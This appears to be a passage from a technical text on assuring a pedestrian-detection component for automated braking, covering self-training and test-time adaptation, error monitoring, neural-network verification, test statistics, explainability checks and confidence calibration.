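According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, self-training has become the dominant approach for adapting segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The network produces its own labels (pseudo-labels) for the new images and trains on them. Li and colleagues adapted a network from Cityscapes, with 2,975 labelled training images of streets in clear weather, to ACDC, with 1,600 training images of fog, night, rain and snow, whose labels they did not use. The basic procedure is:

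1. Keep two copies of the network, a student and a teacher.
2. Let the teacher label every pixel of an ACDC image.
3. Weight those labels by the share of pixels on which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. An image with 60% such pixels gets a weight of 0.6.
4. Train the student on an altered version of the image with these labels, and on Cityscapes images with their true labels.
5. Set each teacher parameter to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's, and repeat.

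The slow averaging keeps one bad batch from spoiling the labels. After 1,000 steps, the original teacher still accounts for about 37% of the current one.

Li and colleagues added a step for background classes such as road and sky. They copied pixels from patches where the teacher's confidence was high into patches of the same class where it was low, and trained the student to make the same prediction as before. In a smaller version of the system, this raised the mean intersection over union (mIoU) from 62.6% to 64.5%, while mixing patches from different classes lowered it to 60.5%. For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, and then averages over the classes.

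On the ACDC test images, the full system scored 75.7%. Some of the other results from 2026 are:

- *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9%, also without ACDC labels.
- *LiDSeg* (2026) reports 75.07% for a network fine-tuned with ACDC labels.
- *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026), which concentrates on the step from simulation to real streets, reports 49.5% for clear to adverse weather.

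These figures do not show that labels are unnecessary, because they come from different networks. Li and colleagues started from a large pretrained DINOv3 network. An earlier method they built on had scored 70.4% with an older network, and their addition improved on that method by only 1.3 to 2.0 points when both used DINOv3. Most of the 5.3-point improvement therefore seems to come from pretraining.

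Self-training can also reinforce mistakes. If the teacher labels a snow-covered pavement as road, the student learns the error and passes it back to the teacher. A missed pedestrian is worse, because the pseudo-label trains the student to treat the person as background. A confidence threshold removes uncertain labels but does not catch errors the teacher makes with high confidence.

### Entropy minimisation on the road

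With only the live stream, a network can't wait for a training run. Tent, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2021, makes the network more confident about each batch of images as it arrives. It changes only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal features. After each batch, it takes one step

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇H(θ_{t−1}),

where H is the average entropy of the outputs, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section.

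Minimizing entropy may restore accuracy in bad weather, which often makes outputs less certain, but it can also make wrong outputs more certain because entropy doesn't depend on the correct label. If the network calculates the probability of a pedestrian as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the gradient of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p), so a gradient-descent step of size 1 on z raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.62 and lowers one of 0.40 to 0.38. If the 0.40 belonged to a half-hidden person, the update has made the wrong prediction more certain.

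All images share the same parameters, so the most common answer in a batch can spread to the other images. In the extreme case, the network collapses and gives every image the same confident answer, which has almost no entropy. Maharana and colleagues report that Tent's error on a set of corrupted photographs was 20.7% in one round but can exceed 50% after ten rounds of the same corruptions, which is worse than the unadapted network's 43.5%.

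The survey also compares methods on ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow from ACDC. The scores are mIoU.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Tent | 67.8% | 37.5% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| CoTTA | 71.5% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Hybrid-TTA | 74.2% | 45.5% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 62.2% |

CoTTA uses an averaged teacher and resets randomly chosen parameters to their original values. Hybrid-TTA chooses how to update the network for each image. At night, even the best method gained only 5.2 points and still scored far lower than it did in fog.

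Maharana and colleagues attribute Tent's poor result to the network, which lacks the kind of normalisation layer Tent was built for. But in *Shared & Domain Self-Adaptive Experts with Frequency-Aware Discrimination for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent matched the unadapted network at 56.7% in the first round, then fell to 55.9% and 55.0%, while CoTTA stayed at 58.6%. The decline suggests that errors also accumulated from one update to the next.

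Adapting to a new domain is harder with driving video than with most benchmarks. Normalisation-based methods generally need batches of at least 64 images. At SMIRK's rate of ten images a second, a car at 70 km/h travels about 124 metres while collecting a batch, and the images all show nearly the same scene. Standard benchmarks also present the corruptions in a fixed order. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) uses a more realistic simulated test in which day gradually turns into night, or clear air into fog.

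### Rejecting bad updates

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added a check that compares the car's actual position with the one predicted by a network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The loss is the entropy of the perception outputs plus the squared distance between the car's observed position and the position the network had predicted for that moment. After each step, the method limits how far the parameters can move. It then keeps the update only if the position error falls, and otherwise restores the old parameters.

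The researchers added severe artificial noise to recorded camera images and tested six driving networks. For one of them, UniAD, the noise raised the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation reduced it to 0.72%. This reversed 35% of the increase but left the rate about two and a half times as high as on clean images. Across the six networks, adaptation reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions and 36% of the increase in path error. The path-error average falls to 25% without one network, whose error rose by only about 2 centimetres and for which adaptation reversed 95% of the increase.

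The position check may also be weaker in real use. The recorded positions came from a drive that the network did not control. If the network were driving, the car would tend to go where the network had planned, so a match between the planned and actual positions would be weaker evidence of a good plan. Fang and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the network was in control and the adapted version avoided a collision, but most of their evidence comes from recordings and from simulations in which other traffic doesn't react.

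### Keeping the verification evidence valid

Domain adaptation ends before release, so the team can freeze the adapted network, test it on verification data from the old and new domains, and install the exact version it tested. With test-time adaptation, the network keeps changing after release, so the verification results apply only to the first version. Maharana and colleagues note that such a network can lose the ability to generalise that its developers validated before deployment.

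Changing only a few parameters doesn't solve this problem. Fang and colleagues changed 0.11% of parameters on average, but normalisation parameters affect every image that passes through their layer. They also kept each parameter within 0.005 of a moving average of its past values. They acknowledge that this doesn't limit its total distance from the original. With their settings, the average can move by 0.001 per update, so a parameter that always moved in the same direction could be 1.0 from its verified value after 1,000 accepted updates. They reset the network after each recorded scene, which prevents such long drifts in the experiment.

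A team can limit the damage from adaptation by resetting the network to its verified values at the start of each trip, or by setting a fixed limit on how far it can move from them. It could also store several verified networks, for example one for day and one for night, and switch between them. A more cautious option is to run an adapted copy without letting it control the car, then test it and submit it for approval as an ordinary update.

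Test-time adaptation can also disable other safety measures. Entropy minimisation raises the network's confidence, so a fallback that starts when confidence drops may not start when it should. An alarm threshold tuned to the original network may not suit later versions. An attacker might also feed the network images that worsen its later performance on ordinary ones.

### Gains in one condition and losses in another

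Adaptation can improve performance under one kind of shift and worsen it under another, as can the training described in the previous section. A method may reduce errors under severe corruption but increase them in conditions the network already handled well. On the corrupted photographs in the survey by Maharana and colleagues, Tent reduced the error under one kind of noise from 72.3% to 24.8%, but raised it from 9.3% to 12.2% when only the brightness changed.

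Gains can also be limited to one kind of weather. *CoPT* (2025) reports a 3.6% improvement over an earlier method in fog, but about the same results as that method in other conditions. The researchers attribute this to fog changing a class's appearance fairly uniformly, whereas at night, lamps light some parts of an object and hide others. Li and colleagues' method also improved results mainly in fog and snow, and they suspect it is less effective on very dark nights. *CD-Buffer* (2026) found that existing test-time methods for object detectors gave inconsistent results across types and severities of weather.

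Adaptation can also improve one measure while worsening another. When Fang and colleagues adapted UniAD using only the position error, they reversed 20% of the increase in path error, but the collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. When they used only entropy, the collision rate fell to 0.83%, but the path error hardly changed. A team that measured only path error would have chosen the version with more collisions.

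Suppose adaptation lowers the detector's error on rainy nights from 8% to 5% but raises it on fine days from 1% to 2%. In the winter mix, the overall error falls from 4.5% to about 3.5%. In the test mix, it rises from 2.5% to 2.6%. The overall effect depends on where and when the car drives, so the error limits for each condition must also cover easy conditions such as fine days.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

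The simplest way to estimate a network's error rate in a new domain is to subtract its average confidence from 100%. This estimate is often too low because networks tend to be overconfident after a domain shift. Comparing two networks gives a more reliable lower bound. If they give different answers on 6% of images, at least one is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 6% and at least one network has an error rate of 3% or more. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are correct, since both may miss the same person in an image.

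Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for networks that change during use. It counts an image as uncertain if one minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. For a loss of 0 or 1, their lower bound on the average error rate is essentially

share of uncertain images in use − share of held-out images that were uncertain but correct.

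Suppose the original network was wrong on 2.5% of held-out images and uncertain but correct on another 3%. If the network is uncertain on 9% of images on the road, its error rate there is at least 6% (9% minus 3%). With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the limit is 4.5%, so the alarm goes off. The full method also allows for sampling error and bounds the probability that it will ever raise a false alarm.

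The bound depends on the assumption that the share of images on which the network is uncertain but correct grows by no more than the share of confident errors. Suppose fog makes the network uncertain but correct on 7% of images, uncertain and wrong on 2%, and confidently wrong on 1%. The true error rate is 3%, but the formula still gives 6%, so the alarm is false. A missed alarm is more dangerous. A collapsed network that confidently reports an empty road is never uncertain, so with a fixed threshold the bound falls to zero or below and there is no alarm.

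Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold for each version of the network by running it on labelled data from the source domain. A car could store such data and use it to check for collapse directly. At SMIRK's slowest measured time of 51.6 milliseconds per image, testing 1,000 stored images would take about 52 seconds. A good result would show that the network still works in the source domain, but not whether it works in the new one.

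The alarm also reacts slowly, because it tracks the average since the start. Suppose a network gets 2.5% of its first 9,000 images wrong and 10% of the images after that. The average error rate passes 4.5% only after about 3,270 more images, or five and a half minutes at ten images a second. This is fast enough to decide whether to withdraw a network, but far too slow to protect pedestrians in the meantime. The guarantee on false alarms also assumes that the data are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not.

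Labelling a small sample from the new domain is often worth the effort. If a team labels 400 independently chosen images and the detector gets 18 wrong, its estimated error rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 6.5%. This estimate is too imprecise to prove that the detector meets a 5% limit, but a sample of this size would quickly reveal a severe drop in accuracy.

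## Testing and verifying the model before release

After training, the team can examine the fixed network before anyone depends on it. To call the network inherently safe, the team would need a complete specification of what it must do, a way to interpret how it works, and a proof that it meets the specification for every input in the operating domain. Nobody can supply all three for a pedestrian detector. Mohseni and colleagues describe two partial remedies, which are to specify the training data instead of the behaviour, or to split the component into smaller ones whose simpler tasks are easier to specify and check.

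The team has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes verification from testing by the guarantee each provides. Verification must come with a mathematical proof or at least a stated error bound. Testing provides no such proof, but it works on networks of any size.

### A proof for every nearby input

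Because nobody can define "pedestrian" formally, developers usually verify a substitute called local robustness. They take an image x that the network labels correctly and try to prove that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,

where i runs over the pixel values and ε is the largest change allowed to any of them. Testing cannot settle this, because even a small image has too many such variants to try them all.

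Verification tools work with ranges instead of single images, a technique called bound propagation. Consider a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

A positive score means "pedestrian". For the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3.

With ε = 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves the property.

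With ε = 0.1, the same method gives h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0.2, so the score is at least −0.1. This settles nothing, because the calculation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. The tool can split the problem at the point where h₂ switches on:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 1, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since x₁ is never smaller than x₂ in this range, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. The score simplifies to 1.1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.5.

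The property holds in both cases, so the tool has proved it. With ε = 0.2, the property is false because the input (0.6, 0.6) is now allowed, and its score is 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1.

This splitting is called branch and bound. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Good tools avoid most splits by keeping formulas such as 1.1 − 2x₂ for as long as possible instead of reducing them to ranges.

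### What current tools can prove

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools on the same problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

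| Network | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
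| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all the properties for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the kinds of layers and on the size of the input region each property covers, and some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

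The proportions don't estimate how often a network is robust, because the benchmarks' designers chose the images. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet photographs and the transformers, they removed images that a basic method could already verify. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and a proof of robustness doesn't correct a wrong label. Networks trained to make such proofs easier (certified training, a defence against attack) were much less accurate when the region was larger. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool proved 66.0% both correct and robust at ε = 2/255. For a network of the same design at ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

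One benchmark that resembles SMIRK's task uses a detector from the YOLO family. Verifiers must prove that at least one predicted box still matches the object when the image changes slightly. The winning verifier proved this in 66 of 72 cases. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. SMIRK's camera images have more than 130 times as many pixels.

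The changes in these properties are also far smaller than those on a road. Another benchmark covers camera movement, but Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the distance. A proof of this kind covers certain tiny disturbances around one image, but not a different pedestrian or the same one in a reflective jacket.

An assessor should also ask how reliable the verification tool is. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, for 94. These penalties cover both invalid counterexamples, which waste a developer's time, and false proofs, which could make a dangerous network look safe. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, but no other tool proved more than 123. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so that benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof. Rounding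 is another problem, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the car's computer rounds at every step. A proof would be more credible if two independently written tools agreed on it. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that another program can check.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Developers could write a more meaningful specification for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

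All these inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could express requirements as inequalities. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten such requirements. One is, in essence, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges, not just inputs close to those from a few recorded flights.

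The competition checks four of these properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original calculations took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample gives developers a specific encounter to examine, and they may then need to change the network, the property or the surrounding rules.

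Even the 139 proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they respond to that advice and on the advice that follows. Verifying that whole loop requires a model of the aircraft's motion as well as the network.

A pedestrian detector has no list of inequalities comparable to the one for ACAS Xu, but teams can apply the same verification approach to components downstream of the camera. A small network or rule that uses distance, speed and detection confidence to decide when to brake has few inputs, so a team could verify it over their full ranges.

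### Coverage of neurons and coverage of the domain

Testing provides most of the evidence about the detector itself, and testers need a way to decide what to test. Running every line of code reveals little about a network, so researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Pei and colleagues used it in their 2017 testing tool, DeepXplore. Intuitively, Huang and colleagues explain, high coverage suggests that the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour and left fewer faults undetected.

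Their small example network shows a weakness in neuron coverage. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and six hidden neurons. The input (0, 1) activates four of these neurons, and (1, 0) activates a fifth. The sixth neuron computes −2 times the second input, so no permitted input can make it positive. These two tests therefore reach the highest possible coverage but leave almost all of the input range untested.

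In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to produce a narrower range of outputs. Such results explain why the measure lost favour. It may help a developer notice unused parts of a network, but a high value shouldn't be used in a safety case as evidence of thorough testing.

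Testers can measure how well the tests cover the operating domain. They divide the domain into slices, such as children, running pedestrians or people at the edge of the image, and report the results for each. SMIRK's testers chose nine slices, including the full set, because of known technical weaknesses or fairness concerns. The testers worked for a different company from the network's developers and used the verification data.

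### SMIRK's model-level tests

The table compares the results on the verification data with four of SMIRK's requirements. The safety cage is the set of checks, including the outlier detector, that can reject a detection.

| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
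| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row gives two limits, one from the requirements and one from the results. The position error was at most 12.8 cm, well below the 50 cm limit. The detector alone had too many false positives. The cage corrected this but also caused more misses. Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met all its requirements.

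The slices raise doubts about that conclusion. The verification data contain three human figures, each in about 67,600 images.

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The child has the worst total, with 4,329 misses, but 4,035 of them occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the operating domain. Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome slice, checked that slice separately and found that it met the limits. They did not publish such a check for the construction worker.

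According to the reported counts, the component with the cage missed people within 50 metres in 2,927 images. Of these, 249 showed the child and at most 87 the businesswoman, so at least 2,591 showed the construction worker. All three appeared in the same scenarios, each in roughly 29,000 images at that range. The component therefore missed the construction worker in an estimated 9% of his images, above the 7% limit.

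SMIRK must also recognise people of any appearance, so this result deserved the same attention as the child's. The detector alone found the man in almost every image, but the cage then rejected him. His clothes may have differed too much from those of the three figures in the training data, although the tests don't establish the cause. He is the only man in the verification data, so results for the "male" slice can't separate the effects of his sex, clothes and body shape. Testers need several people in a slice before they can attribute a difference in results to the characteristic that defines it.

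### System-level tests and simulation

The system-level tests ran the complete braking system in the simulator. Borg and colleagues used pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values of any two features at least once. This reduced 2,430 possible combinations to 25 for scenarios with pedestrians, and 324 to 13 for scenarios with other objects. They also repeated the scenarios, randomly changing each number by up to 10%.

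In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK began to brake at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. One of the two collisions was the run described earlier, in which the pedestrian ran towards the car and SMIRK hardly slowed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. SMIRK never braked for the other objects, and the randomly altered runs passed too.

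The 25 scenarios cannot cover all pairs, although Borg and colleagues say they do, because six figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs and 25 runs can include at most 25 of them. Only one run had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it ended in a collision. None of the four runs with the construction worker ended in a collision, so the system tests didn't reveal the weakness visible in the model tests. The model tests couldn't have revealed that SMIRK sometimes starts braking too late.

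A fixed list of scenarios can easily miss the dangerous ones. Testers can instead search for failures:

1. Choose the features to vary, such as the pedestrian's starting point and both speeds.
2. Run a varied first set of scenarios and score each by the smallest distance between car and person, or by the speed at impact.
3. Generate new scenarios close to the worst ones.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then check that each failure could plausibly happen.

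Two SMIRK runs ended with the car one metre and three metres from the pedestrian. Both runs would be good starting points for a search.

In the competition, the success of searching for violations varied with the tool and the benchmark. SobolBox, which samples inputs evenly and then concentrates on the most extreme outputs, found 42 of the 47 violations in ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but only 203 of 662 in a text classifier with 30 inputs. SuperSimple, which uses the network's gradients to guide its search, found all 662. On a benchmark designed to hide violations from such searches, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that no failure exists. The failures a search does find can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the search concentrates on bad cases.

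Simulated results also depend on how closely the simulator resembles the road. In SMIRK's tests, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all other objects shared a simple spherical signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The lack of variety in the images is another limitation. A simulation can reveal errors in the timing and logic of braking, but it is much weaker evidence that the detector will recognise real people.

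A team can measure the gap between simulation and reality by repeating a sample of the simulated scenarios on a test track with a mannequin. It should compare both whether the car stops in time and the distance at which the system first detects the person. If the car detects the mannequin at 60 metres in simulation but at 35 metres on the track, the simulator overstates the detection distance, even if the car stops in both cases. The track tests should include clothing and lighting that the simulator reproduces poorly, since agreement in easy conditions is weak evidence of agreement in hard ones.

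### How many successful trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of encounters. The chance that it passes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If testers want 95% confidence, they look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

After 42 successes in a row, a failure rate of 7% or more is implausible, because a system with a 7% failure rate would have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing all 42 trials (0.93^42). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 successes. The 1 in 10,000 limit comes from the earlier SMIRK example, which assumed that drivers come to rely on the system. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two failures raise it to about 63,000. If the team retrains the network after a failure, the old successes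 no longer count in full, because they came from a different network.

The trials must be independent and resemble actual use. SMIRK's verification data contain about 200,000 images of people, but these come from only 1,848 scenarios. Even if SMIRK had succeeded in every scenario, the results would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 600 for encounters like the simulated ones. The sample for testing which people SMIRK can recognise is just three human figures. At the same level of confidence, a component that recognised all three could still fail on up to 63% of the population.

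Each slice also needs its own trials. A team would need 600,000 successful encounters in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of 20 slices. In practice, teams need to reserve such strict limits for a few critical slices and use other evidence for the rest.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

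3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20%, they would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release. Larger fleets collect miles faster, but a fleet on public roads also exposes the public to the risk that it is measuring.

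Developers can learn sooner by measuring events that are more frequent than fatal crashes, such as hard braking or near misses, but they then have to show that these events predict deaths. For example, a software change that makes the car slower to react could halve the number of hard-braking events while making fatal crashes more likely.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Tests and proofs mostly check how the model behaves. An assessor who can also read the model can sometimes find a fault that no test would trigger. Varshney therefore argues for models that are readable by design, such as the list of rules from which a reviewer could delete the rule about the hospital's scanner.

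The argument for using a readable model is strongest when it performs about as well as an opaque one, which is most likely when the inputs are few and meaningful. Mohseni and colleagues note that such simple models are also much easier to verify formally. Nobody has a short list of rules that detects pedestrians in camera images nearly as well as a deep network. A team can still keep the opaque part small by using the network only for detection and writing the braking decision as readable rules.

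Explanations added after training are weaker evidence because they can differ from what the network computes. Suppose a team explains a detector with a simple model that gives the same answer on 97% of images. If the detector errs on 2.5% of images, all its errors could be among the 3% where the two models disagree, and a reviewer who read the simple model would learn nothing about them.

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an output, have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change greatly. Maps from some methods, such as plain gradients, did change, but those from guided backpropagation stayed much the same and resembled the output of an edge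 detector. Such a map would outline a pedestrian even if the network had not learned to recognise one.

An assessor should therefore first ask whether the chosen method passes this check on the network in question. Even if it does, a sensible map for one image doesn't show that the network will handle the next one correctly. A suspicious map is more useful because it suggests an experiment. Suppose the detector misses a man in a reflective jacket, and the map highlights the jacket's reflective strips. The team can repeat the scene without the strips. If the detector now finds him, the strips contributed to the miss in that scene, and the team can add people wearing reflective strips as a new test slice, with different people and lighting.

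Explanations are also useful after release. Huang and colleagues point out that established industries certify products beforehand and also investigate unexpected behaviour. Investigators can test a proposed explanation of a crash by altering the recorded images and running the network again, but only if the company has kept the recordings and the exact version of the network that was controlling the vehicle.

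## Estimating uncertainty and declining to predict

Tests before release give an average error rate, but a car has to act on one image at a time. A detector that errs on 2.5% of images would be much safer if it could flag the images it is probably wrong about. It could then decline to predict on those images and leave them to another sensor or a person.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability of being right

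The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Suppose a network gives "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "sign" scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100, with 94% for "pedestrian". It does this even for an untrained network, so the 94% may not match how often the network is right. Many detectors use a separate function for each class instead of softmax, but their scores have the same limitation.

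Training often makes a network's confidence scores too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss, −ln p(correct label), by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. In one experiment, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

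A network is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, developers group a labelled test set by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

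| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | | | | 3.7 points |

The ECE can be low even when confidence and accuracy differ greatly in a small group of answers. If they differed by 40 points in 100 of the 10,000 answers, that group would add only 0.4 points to the ECE. Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference in any group. A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. On data where 98% of images show a pedestrian, a classifier that always answers "pedestrian, 98%" is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the 2% without one.

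### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is to divide all the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 94% to 74%. The classes stay in the same order, so the network's answer doesn't change. Developers freeze the network, run it on held-out labelled images, and choose the T that gives the lowest average −ln p(correct label).

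For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% in this way. Newer networks may have a different initial ECE, so a team has to measure the ECE of its own network.

Temperature scaling relies on the held-out images coming from the same distribution as the images in use. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift. A temperature fitted on images from clear days may therefore be wrong in fog.

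In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) trained a second model to estimate the probability p that a box from a YOLO detector contains a real object. If a missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, keeping the box has an expected loss of 1 − p and discarding it, λp. The best rule is therefore to keep the box when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. On held-out images from the collection used for fitting, the expected calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog images from another collection, 17% of the boxes with estimates near 9.1% contained real objects. These estimates were too low, so the rule would discard some boxes that it should keep.

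### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, arises when the image lacks information. If a person is 90 metres away and half hidden by a hedge, even a perfect network might be unable to tell that a person is there. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, comes from what the network has not learned, such as what a wheelchair user looks like. Definitions vary, and the 2020 paper by Mohseni and colleagues describes data uncertainty as uncertainty about unknown samples, which most researchers would count as model uncertainty.

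Comparing several networks can separate the two. Take the entropy of their average prediction as the total uncertainty and the average of their individual entropies as the data uncertainty. The difference is the model uncertainty:

H(average p) − average H(p).

If two networks both give "pedestrian" 50%, the total entropy is 1 bit and each network's own entropy is also 1 bit. The difference is zero, so the uncertainty lies in the data. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are model uncertainty.

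The distinction helps a team choose a remedy. The team can label more images like the second one, but the first image requires a better camera, a second sensor or a lower speed. The calculation cannot detect mistakes that all the networks share.

### Ensembles, dropout and single-pass estimates

| Method | Mechanism | Uncertainty it estimates | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Train several networks from different random starts and compare their answers | Data and model | One pass and one set of parameters per network |
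| Dropout sampling | Run one network repeatedly, each time with different neurons switched off at random | Data and model | Many passes, at least through the layers with dropout |
| Single-pass variance | Train one network to output a variance with each prediction | Data | One pass |

For a single-pass estimate of a box coordinate, the network predicts a value μ and a standard deviation σ. If the true value is y, the loss is

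(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

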